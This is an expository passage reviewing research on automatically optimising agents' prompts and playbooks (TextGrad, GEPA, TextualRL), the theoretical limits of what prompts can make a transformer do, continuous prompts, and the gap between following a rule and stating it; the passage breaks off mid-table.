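Systems that optimise a text automatically borrow their procedure from the training of networks. In gradient descent, the standard training method, a program runs the network on some examples, measures the error, calculates how much each weight contributed to it, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. A text has no numbers to shift, so a language model does the work of the calculation. Each round has four steps:

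1. The agent attempts some training tasks with the current text in its context.
2. A model reads the trajectories and scores and criticises the text.
3. A model edits the text to meet the criticism.
4. A program tries the edited text on held-out tasks, which the critic has not seen, and keeps the edit only if the score rises.

Reflexion lacks the fourth step, which favours text that also helps on other tasks.

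### TextGrad and the gradient analogy

TextGrad, which Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, follows the analogy closely. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) breaks this kind of update into three requests to a language model. The first asks how the answer should change to get a better evaluation, the second asks how the instructions should change to improve the answer that way, and the third asks for the new instructions. For example, if a model answers "about 3 metres" when the correct answer is 3.2, the first reply might be that the answer needs a decimal place, the second that the instructions don't mention precision, and the third a prompt that mentions it.

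The first two requests imitate the chain rule of calculus, which multiplies a weight's effect on the output by the output's effect on the error to get the weight's effect on the error. In a system with several modules, each a separate model call with its own prompt, TextGrad passes comments back from module to module, much as training a neural network passes errors back through its layers.

Vassilyev and colleagues call the correspondence between revising instructions and training parameters "functional, not formal". There is no error function to differentiate, and a criticism can be vague, contradictory or wrong. Melcer and colleagues add that revising instructions has no equivalent of step size.

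Melcer and colleagues also tested whether criticism works like a gradient, in which case training on wrong answers should make the prompt worse. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they told the optimiser that wrong answers were correct on expert-level science questions, puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with invented operators. Test accuracy did not fall significantly on any of the three. The main comparisons, with 30 runs per condition, had about a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, so they could have missed a smaller one. Leaving out the correct answers altogether did reduce accuracy on the liar puzzles. Melcer and colleagues think the edits mostly improved the format and added general advice, such as to reason step by step or stay within the length limit, and rarely drew on any particular question.

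### How GEPA searches

A method that always edits its best text so far can get stuck once no small edit improves it. In *GEPA*, short for Genetic-Pareto, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) keep a pool of candidates instead. There are far too many possible prompts to try them all, so a practical search settles for a good one. GEPA's search runs as follows:

1. Choose a candidate from the pool, and choose one of its modules in rotation.
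2. Run the candidate on three training tasks, collecting the trajectories, the scores and any comments from the evaluator, such as a compiler's error messages.
3. Show all this to a model along with the module's prompt, and ask for a better prompt. This step is called reflective mutation.
4. Run the new version on the same three tasks, and discard it unless its score is higher.
5. Add a successful version to the pool, and score it on every task in a validation set.
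6. When the budget of rollouts runs out, return the candidate with the best average on the validation set.

In step 1, GEPA chooses which prompt to edit using the scores on individual validation tasks. It keeps only the candidates that achieve the highest score on at least one task, then drops any that another candidate matches or beats on every task. It picks among the rest with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which each is best. If prompt A is best on three tasks and prompt B on a fourth, GEPA edits A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, even if B's average score is much lower. Keeping B is useful because it may contain a lesson that A lacks.

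In tests with Qwen3 8B on four tasks, GEPA's rule for choosing which candidate to edit raised the average score by 12.4 points. The gain was 6.1 points when the search always edited the best candidate and 5.1 when it kept the best four.

GEPA can also merge two candidates that descend from the same ancestor but have improved different modules. The merged version takes each module's prompt from the candidate that changed it. Merging raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score over six tasks from 65.2 to 66.4 but lowered Qwen3 8B's from 54.9 to 52.4. On GPT-4.1 Mini, TextGrad scored 59.1 and the original prompts 53.0, both below GEPA without merging.

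The resulting prompts contain recognisable lessons. One module writes a second search query after reading a summary of the first results. Its original prompt only named the inputs and the output. GEPA's version tells the module to search for what the first query missed and not to rephrase the question. If the summary covers a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, the second query should search for the region.

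### GEPA against GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues report that, with Qwen3 8B, GEPA without merging beat GRPO by an average of 6 percentage points over six tasks, and by up to 20, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task.

| Task | Original | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
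| IFBench (precise constraints on the output) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

The ratio of 35 comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. GRPO ended with a lower score than the original model on that task, so the ratio compares a run that raised the score slightly with one that lowered it. Over complete runs, GEPA used about a sixth as many rollouts as GRPO on average.

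The two methods also received different information. On HotpotQA and HoVer, which account for most of GEPA's advantage, GEPA received feedback from the evaluator on which documents the search had not yet found, while GRPO received only a score. Xu and colleagues' theory predicts that such feedback lets an agent learn in far fewer attempts, wherever it stores what it learns. The comparison therefore cannot separate the benefit of learning in text from the benefit of better feedback.

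It also doesn't show how far GRPO could get with more training. Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects have used up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. For their own GRPO runs, they mostly used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and needs fewer computing resources. They tried training the whole network only on a shorter version of HoVer, where the gap was similar. The results do show that revising an 8-billion-weight model's prompts with a few thousand rollouts can improve it more than GRPO did with 24,000 in this set-up.

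### Later tests, and where weights win

GEPA's gains have held up in some later tests but not in others. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on the MATH-500 problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. Much of the gain came from changes in answer format. For example, the new prompt asked for exact values instead of decimals, so answers that had been close but not exact now matched. The result comes from a single run of the optimiser, so another run might have found a worse prompt.

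*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used GEPA to search for a prompt that would make Qwen3-8B endorse people's actions in the same cases as human respondents did, but in about 8,000 evaluations GEPA found no prompt better than the original. In *GFlowPO* (2026), GEPA reached 77.0% on a task called Letters List, while a method that trains the weights of the prompt-writing model reached 95.3%. Both methods produce a written prompt, so a better prompt existed that GEPA did not find.

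Lakshya Agrawal, GEPA's first author, also co-wrote *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), the clearest case for changing the weights. He and his co-authors state that optimising text alone typically cannot match the gains from training. In their method, GEPA revises a set of prompts for the current model, reinforcement learning trains the model with those prompts, and the cycle repeats.

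After this joint training, Tiwari and colleagues tested the new weights and the new prompts separately. On mathematics, the new weights accounted for almost all of an improvement from 20.0% to 47.2%, perhaps because the starting model was poor at following instructions. On a hard version of HoVer, the new prompts alone gave 10.6%, the new weights alone 11.6%, and both together 21.2%. Because these weights were trained to work with the prompts, the 11.6% understates what training only the weights can achieve. They estimated from learning curves that reinforcement learning alone would level off at 17.3%, and the joint method at 25.0%.

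Text was most useful at the start of training. On a puzzle about finding a path through a graph, the untrained model almost never succeeded, so reinforcement learning alone had almost no successes to reinforce and made no progress for about 250 steps. With GEPA, the model began to earn rewards after about 50 steps, because the feedback showed where each path went wrong.

### Useful rules that agents failed to find

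Ray and Goyal (2026), in *From Agent Failures to Text Policies*, tested separately whether an agent can follow a useful rule and whether it can discover one. They used two frozen models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on TextWorldExpress, which has eight families of short text games about such things as sorting objects, reading maps and finding a coin. Their four tests were:

- Capacity: people wrote one rule of 15 to 38 words for each family, and the agent played with these rules in its context.
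- Evidence: the agent's own model wrote a rule for each family after reading three attempts, either as short summaries or as nearly complete step-by-step records.
- Counterfactual: the program returned to a state in a failed game and tried two different actions from it, so that the model could compare their results directly. A control group of learners spent the same number of rollouts on complete retries.
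- Search: GEPA revised one set of instructions for all eight families, with the same 7B model acting and reflecting.

| Test | Comparison | Difference in success, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Human rules against the fixed prompt | +5.00 (1.88 to 9.38) |
| Evidence | Rules from full records against rules from summaries | +3.75 (0.00 to 8.12) |
| Evidence | Rules from full records against the fixed prompt | −1.88 (−5.62 to 1.88) |
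| Counterfactual | Rules from compared actions against rules from retries | +0.31 (0.00 to 0.94) |
| Counterfactual | Rules from compared actions against the fixed prompt | −1.25 (−3.75 to 0.00) |
| Search | GEPA against the fixed prompt | +1.25 (−3.13 to 5.63) |

The human-written rules raised the success rate from 15.63% to 20.63%, so these agents could benefit from good advice. Better evidence led to better rules, but none of the learned rules reliably beat the fixed prompt.

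Ray and Goyal then classified the 32 rules from the evidence test. Only seven were usable strategies. Nine were sensible but too general to settle the next move. The other sixteen were wrong or malformed: nine misstated the goal or the cause of a result, five copied details from one particular game, and two could not be carried out as written. For example, Mistral's rule for finding the coin was to take it once a south door was open, even if no coin was in sight. One person classified the rules and knew where they came from.

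The validation step made mistakes too. In the counterfactual test, it accepted a coin-game rule that reduced Mistral's wins from 5 in 20 to 1 in 20, and rejected an arithmetic rule that raised them from 1 to 2. Its decisions were based on only eight games per family.

Ray and Goyal conclude that writing and selecting rules is difficult, not following them. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The capacity and search tests each used 160 games per condition, so the agents won eight more games with the human rules than with the fixed prompt, and two more with GEPA. GEPA's interval includes a gain of 5 points, as large as the gain from the human rules, and Ray and Goyal call the result inconclusive. Even with the human rules, the agents lost nearly four games in five, so it is unclear whether better rules exist or the models are too weak. The study covers only small models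 and text games.

### Larger gains from TextualRL and Reflective Context Learning

Two other studies from 2026 report that agents did learn useful text from trajectories. Huai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *TextualRL*, borrow the idea of a group from GRPO and have the agent attempt each task four times with the same text. What happens next depends on the outcomes:

- If some attempts succeed and others fail, a model looks for the first point at which they diverge and proposes at most one edit.
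- If all four succeed, the model compares the task with others like it and looks for shared behaviour worth preserving.
- If all four fail, it looks for a failure shared with other tasks and proposes a repair.

A group whose outcomes are all the same can still produce an edit here, although it would have no effect in GRPO. The critics also record observations that call for no edit, and a second review uses them to narrow or correct the proposals. In one case, a rule for shortening answers gained an exception for proper names. The program then applies at most four edits and keeps the new text only if its validation score rises.

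The table gives average scores over six benchmarks, which cover searching, spreadsheets, documents, mathematics and ALFWorld. GPT-5.5 wrote the edits for TextualRL.

| Agent | No added text | Text by people | TextGrad | GEPA | TextualRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8 | 73.7 | 64.0 | 73.4 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55.6 | 56.1 | 55.5 | 62.9 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.6 | 40.0 | 40.9 | 47.1 | 60.1 |

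The largest gain was on ALFWorld, where Qwen3.5-4B went from 30.6% to 82.1%. When the 27B model was the agent, one instruction TextualRL wrote for this game was to check what the agent is carrying whenever an attempt to take or move an object has no effect. That would have helped the 2023 agents that acted as if they were holding things they had never picked up.

Comparing attempts at the same task accounts for only part of the improvement. With one attempt per task instead of four, Qwen3.8-27B still averaged 68.4.

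Vassilyev and colleagues built Reflective Context Learning by adding counterparts of standard training techniques to the playbook method of *Agentic Context Engineering*. The program could collect several failures before each edit, return to tasks the agent had failed, or give the editor a running record of earlier changes and the reasons for them. This record resembles momentum, which steadies gradient descent by averaging recent steps. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the criticisms and edits.

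With all the additions, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rose from 78.0% to 89.3% on AppWorld's standard tasks and from 28.9% to 37.3% on BrowseComp+, a test of web research. GPT-5.4 Nano rose from 81.5% to 89.1% on AppWorld and from 40.7% to 51.3% on BrowseComp+. GEPA improved both agents' scores on BrowseComp+, but on AppWorld it lowered them in three of four comparisons with the starting text. The additions helped most when the starting text was poor. On AppWorld's harder tasks, Flash Lite starting from an empty playbook reached 72.4% with the additions and 44.2% without them.

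### Overfitting and forgetting in text

A network overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones. Prompts can overfit too. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA revised an agent's prompt for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first set of tasks and to 195 after the second. The new lines were lessons named after individual tasks, some apparently containing details copied from those tasks, and the first set of lessons harmed performance on later tasks. GEPA's standard instructions to the reflecting model may encourage such overfitting, since they include a request for all "niche and domain specific factual information" about the task.

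Held-out tasks protect less against overfitting once a program has used them to choose among many edits. TextualRL's instructions for OfficeQA, a test with business documents, scored 62.5% on the 24 validation tasks but only about 47% on new ones.

Vassilyev and colleagues measured forgetting, in which an edit overwrites a strategy that already worked, by following 57 AppWorld tasks through 30 rounds of editing. Every version of their method solved every task at some point, but no single playbook solved more than 93% of them. With all the additions in use, the agent failed an average of 12.8% of the tasks despite having solved them within the last five rounds. It later recovered 93% of the tasks it lost. Some of these reversals were probably due to chance, since an agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on another with the same playbook.

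### Why the results differ

The model that writes the text is more likely than the size of the acting model to explain why Ray and Goyal's agents learned so little. Qwen3.5-4B is smaller than either of their acting models and still gained more than 20 points from TextualRL, although it is also newer. Ray and Goyal had 7B models write their own rules, while the other two studies mainly used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 as writers. A separate, stronger writer is not essential, since Qwen3.8-27B gained 14.1 points on average when it revised its own instructions, but it is larger and much newer than the 7B models.

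A strong model writing the instructions also contributes knowledge that did not come from the agent's experience. Huai and colleagues tested a text that a model wrote in one pass, without revising it based on results. It raised Qwen3.5-4B's score on ALFWorld from 30.6% to 55.2%, nearly half the gain TextualRL achieved.

The amount of experience also differed. Each rule in Ray and Goyal's evidence test came from three attempts, while TextualRL's text for ALFWorld drew on about 620. In Ray and Goyal's search test, GEPA had a few hundred rollouts per model, but these were spread across eight kinds of game. Running the same games with the same 7B agents and a stronger writer would show how much each factor matters.

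Human rules may also be a poor measure of how much text can help an agent. On ALFWorld, human-written instructions slightly lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score, to 28.4%, while the optimised text raised it to 82.1%. Ray and Goyal's agents could therefore gain far more from the best text than the 5 points they gained from human rules.

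## Formal limits on what a prompt can make a model do

Experiments cannot show how good the best possible prompt would be, because nobody can try every prompt, but some limits can be proved mathematically. The simplest comes from comparing the number of possible prompts with the number of possible policies. Others depend on how a transformer spreads its attention over a long text.

### Counting prompts and policies

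A model reads a fixed vocabulary of *V* tokens, so there are *V^n* different prompts of *n* tokens. If the model always writes its most probable next token, each prompt fixes one behaviour, so these prompts can produce at most *V^n* behaviours, which is *n* × log₂ *V* bits. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a token carries at most 16.6 bits and a prompt of 1,000 tokens about 16,600.

A policy that chooses among *A* actions in each of *N* situations is one of *A^N* possible policies, so specifying it takes *N* × log₂ *A* bits. A prompt of 1,000 tokens can therefore specify arbitrary yes-or-no choices in at most 16,600 situations. With 30 actions, roughly as many as in a typical chess position, each situation takes 4.9 bits and the limit falls to about 3,400 situations. A context of a million tokens raises this limit to 3.4 million.

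Just beyond the limit, prompts can produce almost none of the possible policies. With 16,700 yes-or-no situations, prompts of 1,000 tokens can produce at most one policy in 10²⁷. If a policy only has to be right in nine situations out of ten, it needs at least 0.53 bits per yes-or-no choice, so a prompt of the same length might cover 31,000 situations.

These figures apply to arbitrary policies, which have no regularity that the model can use. For example, no text much shorter than a list of randomly assigned telephone extensions can replace the list. By contrast, the instruction "Multiply the two numbers" specifies the answer for nearly 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, because the model already knows the procedure. In tic-tac-toe, specifying an arbitrary choice of square for each of the 5,478 positions could take up to 17,400 bits, or about 1,050 tokens, but the eight rules for perfect play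 take fewer than 90 words.

Counting a network's weights is not enough to tell whether an agent needs a network or could use a policy written in words. A network with 10 million weights of 16 bits each would take nearly 10 million tokens to write out, with as many bits as possible packed into each token. That is an upper limit on the length of its description, and a far shorter text might produce equally good play.

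Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, apply the same argument to a single question. There are too few short prompts to produce every possible long answer, so an arbitrary answer needs a prompt about as long as itself. They also prove that a transformer can come close to this limit. For a given set of questions and a maximum answer length, one can build a transformer that produces any chosen set of answers when given the right prompt, which need not be much longer than all the answers combined. The prompt works as an index number for answers stored in the weights.

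### One network that can run any program

In *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved that prompting is Turing-complete. They constructed a single transformer that can compute anything a computer program can, given the right prompt and unlimited time and memory.

The prompt is a program for an imaginary machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. The machine can move along a tape, write a digit, jump to another instruction depending on the digit in front of it, or halt. An alphabet of 23 tokens is enough to write any such program. The transformer records every instruction it executes in its chain of thought, and uses attention to work out the current contents of the tapes from this record. When the program halts, the transformer writes the result after a special marker.

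This does not conflict with the counting argument, because longer programs need longer prompts and the theorem does not limit prompt length. Its other assumptions are just as generous. Qiu and colleagues constructed the weights rather than training them. Each attention head uses only the highest-scoring tokens, the arithmetic is exact, and the network may write as many steps as the program needs.

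A trained model can also simulate a universal computer. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, used a universal machine with 1,857 rules, each of which reads two symbols and produces one or two new ones. A program shows the model a fixed system prompt and the next two symbols in a string, adds the model's reply to the end of the string, and moves along by one symbol. An automated search revised the system prompt, using the rules the model had got wrong, until Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct applied all 1,857 correctly. The model's replies were deterministic, so checking each rule once was enough to guarantee correct runs of any length. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, had obtained a similar result with Gemini 1.5 Pro and a machine of 2,027 rules.

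Lewandowski's team then repeated the test with untrained networks, whose weights were random. The researchers trained separate networks to translate the symbols into suitable inputs and read the outputs. With this help, the untrained networks also applied every rule. The researchers conclude that a model has its computational power before training, and that training makes it easier to find a prompt that uses it. This evidence is weaker than the result for Llama because the trained translators may have done some of the computation.

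Lewandowski and colleagues also argue that models' failures to explore or to correct their own reasoning, such as those Krishnamurthy's and Huang's teams reported, cannot be due to an inherent limit on what models can compute. This is true of a model with the right prompt and unlimited time, but it is little help to an agent that has to act after a few thousand tokens.

### How attention thins out in a long text

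A standard transformer uses softmax attention, in which every token receives a positive share of the attention and the shares add up to 1. A token's share is proportional to *e* raised to its score, and a network with fixed weights can only produce scores within a fixed range.

Suppose scores range from −5 to 5, and one token scores 5 while all the others score −5. That token receives 96% of the attention in a text of 1,000 tokens, but only 2% in a text of a million. If the range were −10 to 10, it would still receive 99.8% in a text of a million tokens. In every network of this kind, a single token's share of the attention eventually becomes negligible as the text gets longer, but the length at which this happens depends heavily on the network's weights.

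Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, made this precise. In a text of *n* tokens, changing one token before the last can change a network's scores for the next token by at most a constant times

(ln *n*)^(*K*−1) / *n*,

where *K* is the number of layers. For long texts, this shrinks towards zero. A single fixed transformer therefore cannot do arithmetic on inputs of unlimited length if it has to prefer the right token by a fixed margin, even with perfect precision and a chain of thought. With limited precision, it fails whatever the margin.

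Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, proved that transformers with softmax attention can perform any computation when they write out their steps and encode the relative positions of tokens. The two results are compatible if the margin can shrink as the text grows. Qiao and colleagues also point out that many earlier proofs of Turing completeness construct a different transformer for each maximum input length.

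An agent can avoid the problem by keeping its data in an external memory and reading a small piece at a time. Qiao and colleagues prove that an agent with such a memory, simple tools and limited-precision transformers is Turing-complete. The simulation with Llama works for the same reason, since the model's input never contains more than the system prompt and two symbols.

### Prompts that are too short or too long

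Yu and colleagues used the thinning of attention to derive limits on text prompts, which they call hard prompts. A fixed transformer with softmax attention receives a set of questions, each preceded by the same prompt and each with one required answer. The loss for a question is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model writes exactly the required answer. A prompt solves the task if the average loss is below a chosen threshold. The prompt's length may grow no faster than a polynomial in the length of the longest answer.

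No such transformer can solve every task in this way. The proof uses two different questions of equal length whose required answers are the same long text except for the last token. There are too few short prompts to produce every possible text of that length, so some texts require a long prompt. But after a long prompt and a long text, the difference between the two questions barely changes the model's probabilities for the final token, so the model can do well on one only by doing badly on the other.

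A separate theorem covers prompts much shorter than the answer, such as 100 tokens for an answer of 10,000. As answers get longer, the effect of such a prompt on the average loss per token approaches zero. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that a short prompt rarely enables a model to do a long task that it otherwise cannot do.

A prompt can have a large effect on a long output even if it reduces the average loss per token only slightly. A reduction in loss of 0.01 per token adds up to 100 over 10,000 tokens, which makes the exact answer *e*¹⁰⁰ times more probable. The loss for each token is also calculated given the correct text before it, and a short prompt can determine a long output by changing how it starts. For example, "Answer in French" mainly affects the first few words, after which the French text itself keeps the model writing French.

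When the prompt is much longer than the question and answer, the theorem predicts the opposite fault, that the model gives nearly the same answer to any two questions of equal length that end with the same token. For *N* such questions with different answers, the loss is at least about ln *N*, no better than picking one of the *N* answers at random. Yu and colleagues do not calculate how long a prompt has to be before this happens in a real model. Agents have benefited from notes far longer than their questions, such as the 18,282-token playbook that raised accuracy on AppWorld before a rewrite destroyed it.

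Yu and colleagues also ran a small experiment comparing three prompt lengths on 90 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The short prompt asked for a strict step-by-step proof. For the medium prompt, the researchers condensed the problem's solution into a hint about a tenth as long. The long prompt contained the hints for all 90 problems. The table shows how many problems each model solved on its first attempt.

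| Prompt | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | LLaMA 70B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Short request | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Hint for this problem | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| Hints for all 90 problems | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

The hints gave away much of each solution, so their success is weak evidence about the best length for a prompt. All four models did much better with the 90 hints than with none, so they usually found the relevant one. The last row shows some confusion, though, and in one case the model applied a method from a different problem.

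Yu and colleagues recommend making the prompt's length proportional to the answer's. They prove that some specially chosen transformers avoid both faults with such prompts, but they do not prove this for trained models.

### Why both theorems can be true

Qiu's theorem states that one transformer can compute anything if it has the right prompt, while Yu's states that no transformer can solve every task with a prompt. They make different assumptions:

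| | Qiu and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | One, constructed to execute programs | Any fixed transformer of a standard design |
| Attention | Only the highest-scoring tokens count | Every token receives a share |
| Length of prompt | Any finite length | Polynomial in the length of the answer |
| Output | Unlimited working, followed by a marked result | The whole output must match the required answer |
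| Success | The right token ranks first, by any margin | The required answers are probable enough |

The most important difference between Qiu's network and Yu's networks is attention. Qiu's network can pick out one token at any distance and uses exact arithmetic to act on tiny differences, so the influence of its instructions never weakens, whereas in Yu's networks it weakens as the text grows. A trained model also has soft attention, but within the lengths people actually use, it can often focus on a single token sharply enough to follow an instruction. Yu's negative theorem describes what eventually goes wrong as texts grow without limit, and Qiu's positive theorem describes an ideal machine, so neither predicts whether a particular model will follow a page of advice.

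### Finding a prompt and trusting it

Even when a good prompt exists, it may be hard to find. Yu and colleagues prove that finding the best prompt of limited length is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. No known method solves all of those problems in polynomial time.

The proof turns a logical formula into a transformer and a single question with its required answer. A variable counts as true if its token makes up a large enough share of the prompt. Each token of the answer corresponds to a different part of the formula and is probable only if that part is true. Finding a prompt that makes the whole answer probable then amounts to solving the satisfiability problem. The result concerns the hardest cases, with networks designed to be difficult. It rules out a fast method that always finds the best prompt, unless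 every satisfiability problem can be solved quickly. Methods such as GEPA, however, only look for a good prompt.

A prompt that does well on a sample of tasks may still fail on new ones. Yu and colleagues prove that if the sample is large enough compared with the prompt, the success rates on the sample and on new tasks are very likely to be close. For prompts of up to 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, their formula requires a sample of about 945,000 tasks to guarantee a gap of at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. The number is so large because the guarantee covers every possible prompt, including any that fit the sample by chance.

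For the other direction, they construct a network in which a 38-token prompt can produce the right answers to 100 sampled questions and fail on at least 90% of all questions. The prompt identifies which questions were sampled and contains no general rule. In this worst case, success on a sample guarantees nothing about other questions unless the sample size grows at least in proportion to the prompt's length. In practice, a prompt can generalise from far fewer examples if it states a rule that holds across the task, such as that answers should be exact fractions.

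Testing a finished prompt takes far fewer tasks. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, shows that 185 are enough for the same 10-point guarantee, provided that nobody used those tasks to choose the prompt.

### Prompts made of numbers

A transformer first converts each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. A continuous or "soft" prompt supplies vectors directly instead of tokens. Training on a task adjusts these vectors by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed, and the vectors don't have to match any word. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) reports that, for models with more than a billion weights, the trained vectors contain less than 0.01% as many numbers as the model has weights.

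The counting limit is much looser for trained input vectors. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many as a token. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) goes further by training values that enter the network at every layer. It ranks this method as the most powerful, followed by trained input vectors and then ordinary text.

In *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering*, Nakada, Ji and colleagues (2025) construct a transformer that reads its prompt as the description of a second, "virtual" neural network and computes that network's output. To approximate a function of *p* variables with β continuous derivatives to within an error ε, a number of prompt vectors proportional to ε^(−*p*/2β) is enough. With two derivatives, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 3 times as many vectors for a function of two variables, but 316 times as many for a function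 of ten. In principle, a learned value function could be encoded in such a prompt, but as numbers that nobody could read as advice.

Making a continuous prompt longer does not make it as flexible as changing the weights. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, proved that one specially constructed transformer can approximate any function in a broad class, given the right continuous prompt. But they also found sets of two examples that a single-layer transformer cannot reproduce with a continuous prompt of any length.

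Two examples can share a token that needs a different output in each. The prompt can influence this token only through attention, which adds the same vector, apart from scaling, to the token's representation in both examples. If the two outputs require changes in incompatible directions, no prompt can produce both. Training the weights that process the result of attention solves the problem. In experiments on three sets of such examples, adding more prompt vectors stopped reducing the error beyond a certain point, while training those weights reduced it almost to zero.

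Text is a special case of a continuous prompt, so this limit also applies to text. Wang and colleagues proved a similar limit for deeper networks, but only under restrictive conditions on the networks' weights and the size of the numbers in the prompt. Their proof therefore doesn't show that today's models have the same limit.

An agent that stores its lessons in continuous prompts keeps its weights frozen, but it also loses the main advantage of text, because people cannot check or correct those lessons by reading them. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) found a disconnect between learned vectors and the words produced by interpreting them as text.

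### Short instructions that take too long to follow

"Search every line of play to the end, and choose the move with the best guaranteed result" describes perfect chess unambiguously, and a short program could express it exactly. But the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that about 10¹²⁰ different games are possible, and a machine that played through a billion of them per second would need about 3 × 10¹⁰³ years. Even if it examined each of the roughly 10⁴⁷ positions only once, it would need about 3 × 10³⁰ years at the same speed.

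Qiu's transformer could follow this instruction in principle, but it would have to write out the steps of the computation. A computation that takes *t* steps on an ordinary Turing machine takes the transformer up to about *t* log *t* written steps. The prompt stays the same length however long the computation runs, so a short prompt can require an enormous number of written steps.

Tic-tac-toe shows how length and work can be traded against each other. All three texts in the table give perfect play.

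| Text | Length | Work to choose a move |
|---|---|---|
| Search every line of play | One sentence | Up to 362,880 lines of play from the empty board |
| The eight rules | Fewer than 90 words | Checking for rows, threats and forks |
| A table with a move for every position | Up to 5,478 entries | Finding one entry |

The definition of a text-expressible policy has to count this work. If *J(M, c, T)* is the average reward when *M* may write at most *T* tokens before each action, some text *c* no longer than *L* must give

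*J(M, c, T)* ≥ *J(π)* − ε.

With no limit on *T*, the question is almost trivial for a universal machine, since any policy that a short program can compute also has a short text. With a realistic limit, the text has to provide shortcuts, as the eight rules do by naming the few features of a position that matter.

For chess, the one-sentence search takes far too long and a complete table would be far too large. A learned value function avoids both problems because training does a great deal of computation once, in advance, and stores the result in the weights. Judging a position then takes a single pass through the network. A written policy can match it only if rules short enough to read capture most of those judgements and the model can apply the rules in the time it has for a move.

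## When a model can act but not explain, or explain but not act

An agent can follow a rule that it cannot state, so it never writes the rule in its notes, even if the rule is short enough to read and quick enough to apply. An agent can also state the right rule and then not follow it. Philosophers described both cases in people long before language models existed.

### Knowing how and knowing that

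The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. According to Kremer, in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*, Ryle was attacking the doctrine that an action is intelligent only because the person considers propositions, especially rules, while doing it. His main objection was that considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly. If doing it well required first considering another rule, nobody could begin.

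One of Ryle's examples was chess. A clever player tells a stupid one every rule and maxim he can think of, and the stupid player memorises them and can recite them on demand. He may still play stupidly, because he cannot tell when a maxim applies. Philosophers still argue about the distinction between knowing how and knowing that, and Snowdon's *Knowing How and Knowing That*, a later address with the same title as Ryle's, questions whether these are two types of knowledge. Applying the distinction to an agent doesn't require settling that dispute, because stating and doing can be tested separately.

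The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but cannot put into words. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he gave the example of cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side. The sharpness of the curve should be proportional to the angle of the tilt divided by the square of the speed. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and learning it does not help a beginner stay upright.

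An engineer could still build the rule into a self-balancing bicycle. So a skill that its owner cannot explain may have a short, exact description that only some readers can use.

### Rules that models followed but could not state

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) introduces ArticulateRules, a test in which every classification rule can be described in one sentence. Each input is a string of five words or digits, and a rule such as "contains the word 'lizard'" decides whether its label is True or False. The model sees 64 labelled strings, then either labels a new one or states the rule. Some strings contain small changes, such as "shrub" for "bush" or "recieve" for "receive", to check that the model follows the intended rule and not a similar one.

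The table gives each model's average over the three types of rule it applied best. Guessing would score 50% in every column except the last.

| Model | Labelling ordinary strings | Labelling altered strings | Choosing the right rule from two | Stating the rule freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie (13 billion weights) | 93.8% | 76.1% | 43.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion weights) | 99.0% | 89.8% | 44.8% | 7.3% |
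| GPT-4 | 100% | 93.1% | 100% | 71.9% |

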